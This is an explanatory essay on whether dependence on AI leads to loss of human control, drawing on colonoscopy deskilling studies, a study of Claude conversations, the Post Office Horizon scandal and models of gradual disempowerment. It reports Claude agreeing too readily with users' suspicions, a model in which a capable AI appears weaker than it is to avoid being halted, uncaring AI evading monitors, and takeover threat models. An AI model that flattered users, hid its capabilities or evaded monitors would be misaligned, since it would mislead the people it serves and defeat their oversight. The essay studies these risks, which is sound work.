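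Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After the clinics introduced it, the doctors found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors would have missed adenomas in 60 more people per thousand. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

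But the patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of them were also men, who have more adenomas than women. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Their adjustment couldn't account for differences that nobody recorded, however. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that Budzyń and colleagues don't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether the clinics randomly assigned all of the later patients to examinations without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that the time of year or some other trend might explain the change.

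Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months, especially as they still often worked without AI. They may just have looked less carefully. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes moved over less of the image when the software marked it for them. If that habit carried over to the days without AI, the problem would be closer to complacency than deskilling, and easier to reverse.

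A later trial in Norway found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it, but the researchers found no lasting change after adjusting for differences between patients.

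The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with odds up to 24% lower after using AI, so it doesn't rule out a modest loss. A loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in that group. But the software hadn't helped these doctors even while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

Some doctors may even learn from the software. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six endoscopists and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later work. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. The colonoscopy studies show that experts can get worse after using AI, but they don't show that this usually happens.

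Losing a skill also doesn't always matter. Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, but few of us would give up writing for a better memory. Margondai and colleagues reply that writing replaced only memory, while AI can replace judgement, which people need to decide when to rely on AI. They accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. That helps people who have time to practise, but not a doctor whose software fails halfway through an operation.

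### When people ask a chatbot what to think

People also ask chatbots whether their boyfriend is manipulative, whether they should resign and what to say to their mother. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud studied what can go wrong in such conversations. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Douglas and Duvenaud helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

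By their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A woman whose sister hasn't rung for a month might talk to a chatbot about it. The chatbot might wrongly convince her that her sister hates her. It might persuade her that cutting off a relative is right, although she has always valued loyalty. Or it might write a cold message that she sends without thinking and that doesn't express what she feels. She could come away from any of these conversations feeling clearer and more decisive.

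Under this definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off.

The researchers had AI models examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which the models rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. For decisions, "mild" meant asking for advice while keeping the final say, and "severe" meant handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

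Severe cases were rare. The most common, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

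The models also flagged signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, they had typically sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. Small percentages can also involve many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates applied, about 76,000 a day would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

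In these conversations, Claude agreed too enthusiastically with what users already suspected more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. Most users who came to believe something false showed no regret.

The researchers also checked how users felt about such exchanges, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which people had apparently acted on a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when people showed signs, often regret, of having acted against their own values. This is some of the best evidence that people can feel helped while they are losing control of a situation.

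In the same set of rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study doesn't show how the same people would have rated a franker answer, and it treats each conversation in isolation. The models' judgements are also imprecise. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of them came within one level of a human's rating, but that isn't a demanding standard on a four-level scale. Wanting advice is also normal, and people have always deferred to doctors, priests and older siblings, often wisely.

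### The Post Office and Horizon

An organisation that trusts a computer too much can make other people pay for the mistake. From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in thousands of branches, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If there was less in the till, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference.

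Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, repeatedly rang the helpline about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. In 2007 a High Court judge found no fault in Horizon and ruled against him, and legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. Other subpostmasters went to prison. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon's figures.

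The law made it hard for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament then removed this rule, and courts presumed a computer was working unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could rarely produce any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

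A system can be very reliable and still be poor evidence against a particular person. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software gets 99.99% of those 624,000 sets of accounts a year right. It would still produce about 62 false results a year. If all of these were shortfalls, and about 62 subpostmasters a year really did steal, half the people accused because of a shortfall would be innocent, even though a manager could truthfully tell a court that the system was almost never wrong. These numbers are invented, but nobody could have worked out the real ones without investigating the errors.

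Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led a group of 555 who took the Post Office to court. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more. People did correct the computer's errors, but it took them about twenty years.

Horizon gave Post Office managers an exact figure for the money that should be in every till, so they appeared to have excellent control over their branches. Some of those figures were false, and the people best placed to notice were the ones the managers suspected of theft. Horizon wasn't AI, and complacency explains only part of what happened. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with Horizon properly or to disclose them to defendants. An organisation that has already prosecuted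 hundreds of people also has a strong motive not to discover that it was wrong.

### When people trust computers too little

People can lose confidence in a computer after seeing it make mistakes. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants could bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts were better than their own. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

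Beacock and colleagues found much less of it among their chatbot users. That may be because people want only accuracy from a forecasting model, whereas a chatbot that gets an investment figure wrong may still write a good letter. Their participants were also enthusiasts who had already decided that AI was worth using.

In a follow-up study, Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust the model's forecasts. Being able to do so made people much more willing to use the model, and the size of the adjustments they could make had little effect. People seemed to want some control over the result, but not necessarily much. A designer could exploit this by adding a button that changes almost nothing. Letting people make small corrections can also be a sensible way to persuade them to use a model that forecasts better than they do.

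Organisations can also test whether they need a machine and act on the result. Zhou's hospital at Stanford University tried AI software for colonoscopy for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the software and 41.8% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The unit stopped using the software.

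## Can dependence by itself lead to loss of control?

Zhou's hospital could stop using its colonoscopy software because the doctors did about as well without it. If the doctors had come to need it, the seller could have raised the price sharply, and the hospital would probably have paid.

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) treats power as a property of a relationship rather than of a person, since the same person may dominate one neighbour and obey another. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries, and proposes that this power equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if B places a high value on what A supplies, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere.

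A dairy farmer who sells all her milk to one creamery depends on it heavily if she needs the money and the next buyer is 200 miles away. The creamery buys from 300 farms and could easily do without hers, so it can cut the price it pays her and she will reluctantly accept. If it had only three suppliers, she would need it just as much, but it would also need her. Emerson subtracts one side's power from the other's and calls the difference a power advantage. When two parties need each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each still has power over the other.

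He lists four changes that make a lopsided relationship more equal. The farmer could come to want the milk money less, perhaps because she finds a job in town, or she could find another buyer. The creamery could come to value her milk more, perhaps because it wins prizes. Or all 300 farmers could agree to sell together or not at all, which would leave the creamery with no other source of milk.

The farmer might also get used to the creamery's demands. Suppose it requires her to milk at three in the morning to suit its lorries, and after a few years she decides that early rising is good for the character. Emerson calls this "cost reduction". She minds the demand less, but the creamery can still make others. He suggests that the same process may explain how oppressed groups sometimes lose their freedom without feeling much pain.

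Emerson gives no formula for combining how much people value something with how easily they can replace it, because he thinks only observation can show how the two combine. His theory therefore predicts which way power will shift, but not by how much.

### When the other side needs people less

The parties in Emerson's theory are people or groups. A farmer with 200 cows soon depends on her milking robot because she can't milk them all by hand, but the robot makes no demands for her to resist. The company that sells the spare parts can make demands, though it also wants to keep her as a customer. Most people depend on computers in this way. When Horizon wrongly showed that subpostmasters were short of money, they were at the mercy of the Post Office rather than the software.

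An AI agent could be a party in its own right if it pursued goals and could grant or withhold what people needed. But people could lose power even if no AI ever became such a party. Suppose the creamery installs tanks that make milk without cows. The farmer loses all her power over the creamery because it no longer needs her milk, though she needs it as much as before and has bought no machine and changed none of her habits.

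People who worry about relying on computers usually ask how much they need the machines, but in Emerson's theory, how much others need people matters just as much. At present, companies need people as workers and customers, governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers, and AI systems need them to make chips and run power stations.

### An economy, a state and a culture that can run without people

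Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that these systems need people's work and thought to run. This reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy, state or culture that could run without people.

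A woman can buy coffee mainly because somebody needs her work and pays her for it. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of the American economy and payment for labour at around 60%. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. If AI could do nearly all mental work, people might have no other work to move to. Firms would replace their staff because their rivals were doing so, and because copying an AI system is much quicker than training a person.

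Expectations could speed this up. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation won't spend four years learning to translate. There will then be fewer translators, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

As people earned less, businesses would have less reason to make things for them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version, which they call relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but direct an ever smaller share of the economy. In their severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford the basics.

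A state needs its citizens to pay taxes and to staff its offices, police and army. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated forces wouldn't refuse, and they would make a revolt much harder. Governments would also have reason to automate because rival countries would be doing it and software can't be bribed. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted and interpreted laws that no voter could understand.

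The argument about culture is less familiar. A sect that told its members to stop eating would not last long, because an idea needs living people to spread it. This has always limited how much harm an idea could do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such an idea in circulation even as it ruined the people who believed it. They could also test thousands of versions of a message and find the most gripping one faster than people learned to resist it.

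Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney" as an early sign. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is decent evidence that a pattern can spread from one AI system to another through human culture, but very weak evidence that such patterns could harm a culture. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little damage.

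### Why one system might not correct another

The obvious reply is that people could use one of these systems to repair another. For example, if companies stopped needing workers, voters could make the government tax the companies and pay everyone an income.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that this only moves the problem elsewhere. People who used to live on wages would depend on government payments, while the government would no longer depend on taxes from their wages. This would give the state more power over them and leave them less able to influence it. Similarly, if people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI-made media, officials get to decide what everyone may read. If people then strengthen democracy to restrain the officials, more depends on what voters believe, which the media influence.

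Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to weaken the rules, as tobacco companies did for decades through lobbying and advertising.

These connections could also work in people's favour. A healthy democracy can keep an economy fair, and people with secure incomes can more easily be active citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect the harmful effects to dominate because the incentive to replace people would exist everywhere at once. That is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the incentive is. They also assume that AI will eventually be better than people at almost everything. If companies still couldn't run without people doing a tenth of the work, those people could bargain hard.

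Sharma and colleagues, two of whom helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest an earlier stage in which people lose to teams of humans and AI whose human members have largely stopped acting on their own values.

### A government that lives on AI profits

In a hypothetical country, ten million workers earn an average of $40,000 a year, or $400 billion in total. The government taxes wages at 30%, which raises $120 billion, and taxes the AI companies' $50 billion in profit at 20%, which raises $10 billion.

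Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Wages have fallen to $40 billion, AI profits have risen to $600 billion, and the tax rates are the same. The government now collects $12 billion from wages and $120 billion from AI profits, for a total slightly higher than before.

A finance minister might have $4 billion a year to spend on one of two projects. Better schools and clinics would raise wages by 5%, while new power stations for data centres would raise AI profits by 5%.

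| Billions of dollars a year | When people do the work | When AI does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 120 | 12 |
| Tax from AI profits | 10 | 120 |
| Extra tax if the minister funds schools and clinics | 6 | 0.6 |
| Extra tax if the minister funds power stations | 0.5 | 6 |
| Wage tax lost if every worker strikes for a month | 10 | 1 |

At first, the schools and clinics more than pay for themselves, and the power stations lose money. Twenty years later the reverse is true, although the minister is just as kind. A general strike used to cost the government $10 billion a month in lost wage tax, and now costs it $1 billion a month.

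Governments don't fund schools only to collect more tax. A minister who neglected schools could lose the next election in either period. Also, the people who gain power in this example are the owners of the AI companies, who could threaten to move their data centres abroad. The AI systems themselves gain none.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. These states can ignore most of the population if they keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI by the token, a small unit of text, makes the same comparison. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. Many Saudis live comfortably but have very little say in who governs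 them, so their country is a better example of relative disempowerment than of poverty.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found little sign that oil wealth had made them less democratic. Other researchers disagree, but the Norwegian case suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

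*Position* proposes that governments pass the token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their people. This proposal has some tension in it, because the tax would itself give the state an income that didn't depend on its citizens' work. But without such a tax, people who had lost their wages might get nothing.

### Dependence that feeds itself

People's need for AI could grow at the same time. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), describes how each use of AI could create a need for more.

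Suppose a wholesaler sets its prices once a day, and a manager checks them. A rival lets an AI system change its prices every minute, or 1,440 times a day for each product. The wholesaler has to do the same or lose customers. The manager can't check that many prices, so the firm buys another AI system to check the first. Its suppliers then need AI to answer orders that arrive overnight. Ten years later, nobody at the firm remembers how to set prices by hand. Everyone made a sensible decision at each step, and nobody wanted to put a machine in charge.

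Hendrycks and colleagues expect whole economies to grow dependent on AI in this way, until people couldn't remove it from essential services without risking a collapse. In the earlier model of shutdown decisions, people would lose more and more by pressing the off switch. Hendrycks and colleagues think armies would be under the same pressure to rely on AI, because a force without it would lose to one that had it.

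They offer this as a forecast and give no data on how often it happens. Competition doesn't always produce a race that nobody can leave. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and no trader loses customers because everyone has to stop together. A government could similarly require wholesalers to hold their prices for a day, but such a rule would work only on firms within that government's reach. No authority can make rival armies slow down together, so the military version of the argument is harder to answer.

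### A model of people and AI as partners

Some people hope that humans and AI will get on well because they will need each other. The philosopher Mohseni (2026) tested this hope with a mathematical model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both.

The model has two players, the human population and the population of AI systems, which divide a fixed stock of resources. It treats AI systems as if they had preferences but does not assume that they feel anything. If people get a share x of the resources, their welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are for people. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive for people, they need only a fifth of the resources to be as well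 off as before.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and people need 20 of them. The AI produces one unit of output from each unit it keeps if people cooperate, and less if they don't. The table shows when an AI that did not care about people would gain by leaving them the 20 units they need.

| Productivity without people's help | Output if it leaves people 20 | Output if it takes all 100 and works alone | Is it better off with people? |
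|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80 | 30 | Yes |
| 70% | 80 | 70 | Yes |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | No |
| 100% | 80 | 100 | No |

People can stay as well off as before only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its productivity without them. The AI's choice depends on how much it needs people, not on how capable it is, because an AI that produced a thousand times as much would also have a thousand times as much to gain from each option.

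People could also have leverage if they could damage the AI. Suppose its productivity without them is 90%, but fighting them would reduce its output by 15 units. It would then get 75 from a fight and 80 from leaving people alone. Mohseni's main theorem, which combines the two kinds of leverage, says that an uncaring AI will leave people as well off as before only if its need for them and the damage they could do together outweigh the share they require. He doesn't count a peace that rests on threats alone as mutualism, since the AI would prefer people not to exist.

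Even an AI that badly needs people may not treat them well. Suppose people need only 10 units to stay fit for work, the AI has much more bargaining power than they do, and refusing its offer would leave them even worse off. The AI will offer 10 units, and people will accept even though their welfare will fall from 0.63 to about 0.39. A peaceful, voluntary deal can therefore leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

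Bargaining power over an AI belongs to particular groups rather than to humanity as a whole. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another, just as 300 farms can be played off against each other by a creamery. In Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, stays comfortable long after everyone else has lost their bargaining power.

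### What if AI cares about people?

Once AI no longer needs people and people can't hurt it, they depend on its goodwill. The model measures goodwill as the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0% to 100%, with the rest going to its own goal. Suppose people still need a fifth of the resources. An AI whose full potential output is 10 will leave them that much only if it gives their welfare a weight of at least 76%. The minimum is 97% if the output is 100, and 99.7% if it is 1,000. It rises because an AI that could do more with the resources gives up more by leaving people some. The exact percentages depend on arbitrary units, but the minimum rises with potential output in any units.

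Uncaring AI systems might also outcompete caring ones. Suppose systems that keep more resources multiply faster, and caring systems leave 20% of theirs to people. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate 30% of their resources, an uncaring system loses 15% on average. That is less than a caring system gives up, so uncaring systems will spread. If the monitors confiscated 50%, the average loss would be 25%, and uncaring systems would die out. But if the monitors were drawn from the same AI population, the larger penalty would work only while fewer than a fifth of the systems were uncaring, because above that there would be too few honest monitors.

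All of these results need assumptions, and Mohseni says plainly that he hasn't shown them to be true.

| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| AI comes to need people less | Trade can keep people as well off as before, however capable AI becomes |
| The damage people could do shrinks relative to what AI produces | People can protect their position with threats |
| AI's appetite for resources has no limit | Less than near-perfect care may be enough |
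| People would lose land, energy or other resources if they reached no agreement | The partnership ends, but people are no worse off than before AI |
| AI systems that keep more resources spread faster | Caring systems can survive without constant policing |

The argument depends most on the assumption that AI will need people less. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that automation can create new tasks for people as it removes old ones, and if that continued indefinitely, people could keep their leverage. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles. Horses had been indispensable for thousands of years, but that didn't protect them once they were no longer needed. Unlike people, though, horses couldn't vote, own shares or see what was coming, and several critics of gradual disempowerment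 think those differences are decisive.

### Could AI look after people better than they do?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, asks why handing decisions to AI should be bad. He says that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that if AI systems were more capable and truly aimed to benefit people, keeping humans in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Chin and colleagues' definition of control partly supports him. By that definition, someone who reliably gets what she wants with a good adviser's help has more control than someone who fails alone.

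An AI system can serve its owner perfectly and do nothing for anyone else. A bank's AI might serve only the bank and a ministry's only the ministry, and neither would help a tenant who was behind on her rent. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their own political interests, which would help if institutions still had some reason to listen.

People may also want to be able to overrule a good guardian. Mohseni shows that if they value this ability as well as their comfort, an AI with its own goals must care about them enough to accept correction, and the more often they would correct it, the more it must care. So handing over decisions is much safer if the AI would hand them back, but that is hard to be sure of beforehand.

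### Would owners and voters keep their power?

Davidson agrees that people might stop earning wages, but points out that the income would have to go to somebody. If AI systems earned nothing, all of it would go to the owners of companies, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their income at more than 50%.

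In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to recognise "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run but identifiable people would own. They accept that A-corps might come to control much of the economy. But governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and voters could ban AI from critical industries or let an A-corp grow only if it had proved trustworthy.

This is a strong reply to the claim that people would automatically become poor. It is less reassuring for people who own no shares, because they would depend on whoever distributed the money. Kulveit and colleagues describe this shift of burden.

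People can also lose control of something they still formally own. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. However, English kings resisted this loss of control. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his powers and was executed, and James II had to flee the country. If monarchs are a guide, people with formal power tend to notice when they are losing it and fight to keep it.

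Voters would be weaker than kings if nobody had to obey them. A president who loses an election but won't leave office needs the cooperation of soldiers, judges and officials, and enough of them may refuse. With automated forces, the president might not need their cooperation. As Mohseni argues, a law that protects people who have no other leverage depends on the goodwill of whoever enforces it. Voters can still limit the automation of the police and army while those forces consist of people.

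### A few winners instead of none

Davidson doubts most of all that *everyone* would lose power. If AI does what its owners ask, it's hard to see how the presidents of leading countries and the heads of AI companies would lose control. There are only a few dozen such people, and honest AI advisers could warn them. They could then agree to compete less fiercely. He guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

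He calls his notes rough, and the factor of ten is only a guess. But his reasoning is persuasive, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't explain in much detail how the last few powerful people would lose control.

The distinction matters less for everyone else. In the finance minister example, wage earners lost their influence without any AI gaining it. Davidson agrees that people could lose influence this way without a plot, because an elite could let markets and competition take their course. His objection therefore concerns who would end up in control, and it gives most people no reason to think they would.

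Davidson also tries to construct the best case against his own view. In that scenario, some 20 AI companies and several rival blocs compete. People profit from AI systems that spend some resources on worthless goals of their own, and these people adopt beliefs that excuse the waste. Most prefer AI systems that play down the danger. The few who object use AI less, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

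### Could people fix the problems as they appear?

A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but Davidson argues that people could watch a gradual loss of influence happen, understand it better than anyone can today, and use powerful AI to help them respond. He adds that if everyone were losing out, everyone would want to stop it. He therefore thinks most of the work on this problem can wait.

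People do respond to many problems this way, often successfully. But here they would also be losing their ability to respond. In the finance minister's country, a general strike costs the government a tenth as much after twenty years as it did at the start, so workers who wait for clear evidence have much less leverage by the time they get it. Davidson's argument works if people's understanding grows faster than their leverage shrinks, and nobody knows whether it would.

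People would also need reliable warnings. Mohseni finds that if people plan to stop any AI that becomes too capable, a capable AI may have a reason to appear weaker than it is, even if it means them well. Tests would then fail when people needed them. He recommends not basing the decision to halt AI on its capability alone.

Promises are also easier to get early. While people can still stop its development, an AI system, or the company that owns it, might agree to share future wealth. Once it is far stronger, it will have less reason to agree and more ability to escape the terms.

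### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios treat society as a passive audience. He points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes many loops in which one harm worsens another, but hardly any in which harm provokes resistance. He thinks people are unlikely to lose their power without at least attempting a serious revolt. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots that began in 1830. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly educated, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

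Jedlička also expects countries to go different ways. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of its economy, so a single worldwide slide is unlikely. He thinks the greatest upheaval could come before AI reaches the abilities people fear, because people may act on what they expect. He calls this break in society a "social singularity".

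The history of machine-breaking is a good reason to doubt any story in which nobody objects for thirty years, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a government that crushes a revolt may end up stronger. He also warns that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not be as lucky with AI, and he accepts that people could still lose control permanently.

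Resistance also needs leverage. The Hollywood writers had leverage when they went on strike because the studios needed scripts. If the studios could have made equally popular films without the writers, they would have had little reason to negotiate. People who expect society to correct itself are relying, at least partly, on humans still being needed, and AI may remove that need.

### What turns dependence into loss of control

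A woman with type 1 diabetes needs insulin every day to stay alive. It is hard to imagine depending on something more completely, yet in ordinary circumstances the makers of insulin don't run her life.

A woman with diabetes would be in danger if a single company made all the insulin, because she would need its product far more than it needed her business. The company might still charge a fair price unless something pushed it to exploit her need, such as an owner who wanted more money or a rival that would buy the firm if its profits fell. Even then, she would be safe if the government could cap the price or another laboratory could start making insulin within weeks. She would lose control only if the dependence were one-sided, someone or something exploited it, and she had no workable remedy.

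Dependence on AI can also lead to loss of control, but it would have to meet the same conditions. An AI agent with its own goals could exploit people's need, and so could a company or a government. In the wholesaler's case, competition had this effect without anyone intending harm. Dependence can therefore be dangerous even without a power-hungry machine, though heavy dependence alone isn't enough to make it so.

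The three conditions can also develop at different speeds. Competition to use AI already exists, but dependence is not yet one-sided, because AI still needs people to build chips, generate electricity and pay for the service. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of that work still requires people, as well as how capable the systems have become.

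## Is it reasonable to doubt that AI could take control?

Someone may doubt that AI could ever take control because AI still needs people. She may also doubt it because she has never seen it happen, because the idea reminds her of a film, or because she owns shares in an AI company. All of these reasons help explain her doubt, but only the first is relevant to whether she is right.

### Causes and reasons

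The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false purely by its origin. Suppose a man believes that his house will never flood because he couldn't bear to move. That is a bad reason, but he could still be right if the house stands on a hill. His neighbours can check by comparing the height of the land with the height of the river.

The origin of a belief matters more when people have no other way to judge it. But if the man produces a survey, a buyer can check the measurements, no matter who paid for them.

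People on both sides of the argument about AI try to dismiss their opponents' views by questioning their motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and set out to reveal what motivates the sceptics. They also answer the arguments, such as the claim that it's too early to worry, to which they reply that making AI safe may take longer than making it powerful. On the other side, *Nature*'s 2023 editorial compared warnings about AI to "a magician's sleight of hand" and said that they suited technology firms. *Big bang, low bar* objects that *Nature* can't have had the expertise to dismiss leading scientists such as Russell so confidently.

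In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the literature on existential risk and look for its unstated assumptions. They want less attention to the worst conceivable outcome and more to how people build AI into society. Someone who read only this review, or only Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's, could easily conclude that the other side was reasoning badly.

The same habits and motives can make people too calm or too frightened about AI, so these biases don't favour either side. Doubters and believers who accuse each other of bias still have to examine the arguments.

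### How much does it prove that an idea feels absurd?

A feeling that something is absurd is evidence against it only if false claims produce that feeling more often than true ones do.

Suppose an AI takeover feels absurd to a man, but he would give it a 10% chance if he ignored that feeling. Claims about technology that nobody has seen yet feel absurd to him 90% of the time when they are false and 80% of the time when they are true. Out of 1,000 such claims, each with a 10% chance of being true, 100 would be true, and 80 of those would feel absurd. Of the 900 false ones, 810 would feel absurd. So 80 of the 890 claims that felt absurd would be true, or about 9%. The feeling should therefore lower his estimate only from 10% to about 9%.

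These numbers are invented, but they show that the feeling can be very strong and still be almost no evidence. It would be much better evidence if true claims rarely felt absurd to him. If only 10% of them did, the same feeling should lower his estimate from 10% to about 1%.

In some kinds of work, people develop a reliable sense of which claims are absurd. An experienced plumber can recognize a ridiculous quote for a boiler, having priced hundreds of boilers and soon learned what each one really cost. Nobody has had such practice with AI takeovers. But people could test their reactions to claims about AI in general by writing down which predictions sound absurd and checking a few years later whether they came true.

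A gut reaction can also come from a sound objection that someone hasn't yet put into words. If they work out what bothers them, perhaps that no government would give an AI system control of its weapons, other people can check whether the objection is right.

### The case for doubt

One reasonable argument for doubt is that confident predictions of disaster have often failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but far fewer did.

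A takeover also needs many things to go wrong, as Winfield's five conditions suggest. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this argument incorrect because AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. But AI can cause harm, such as clogging a court with fake evidence, without any of Winfield's conditions being met, so their objection doesn't answer the argument.

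The fullest case for doubt is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

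Some people who doubt that AI could take control expect it to change society over decades. Researchers may invent a method suddenly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. The gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads without killing anyone.

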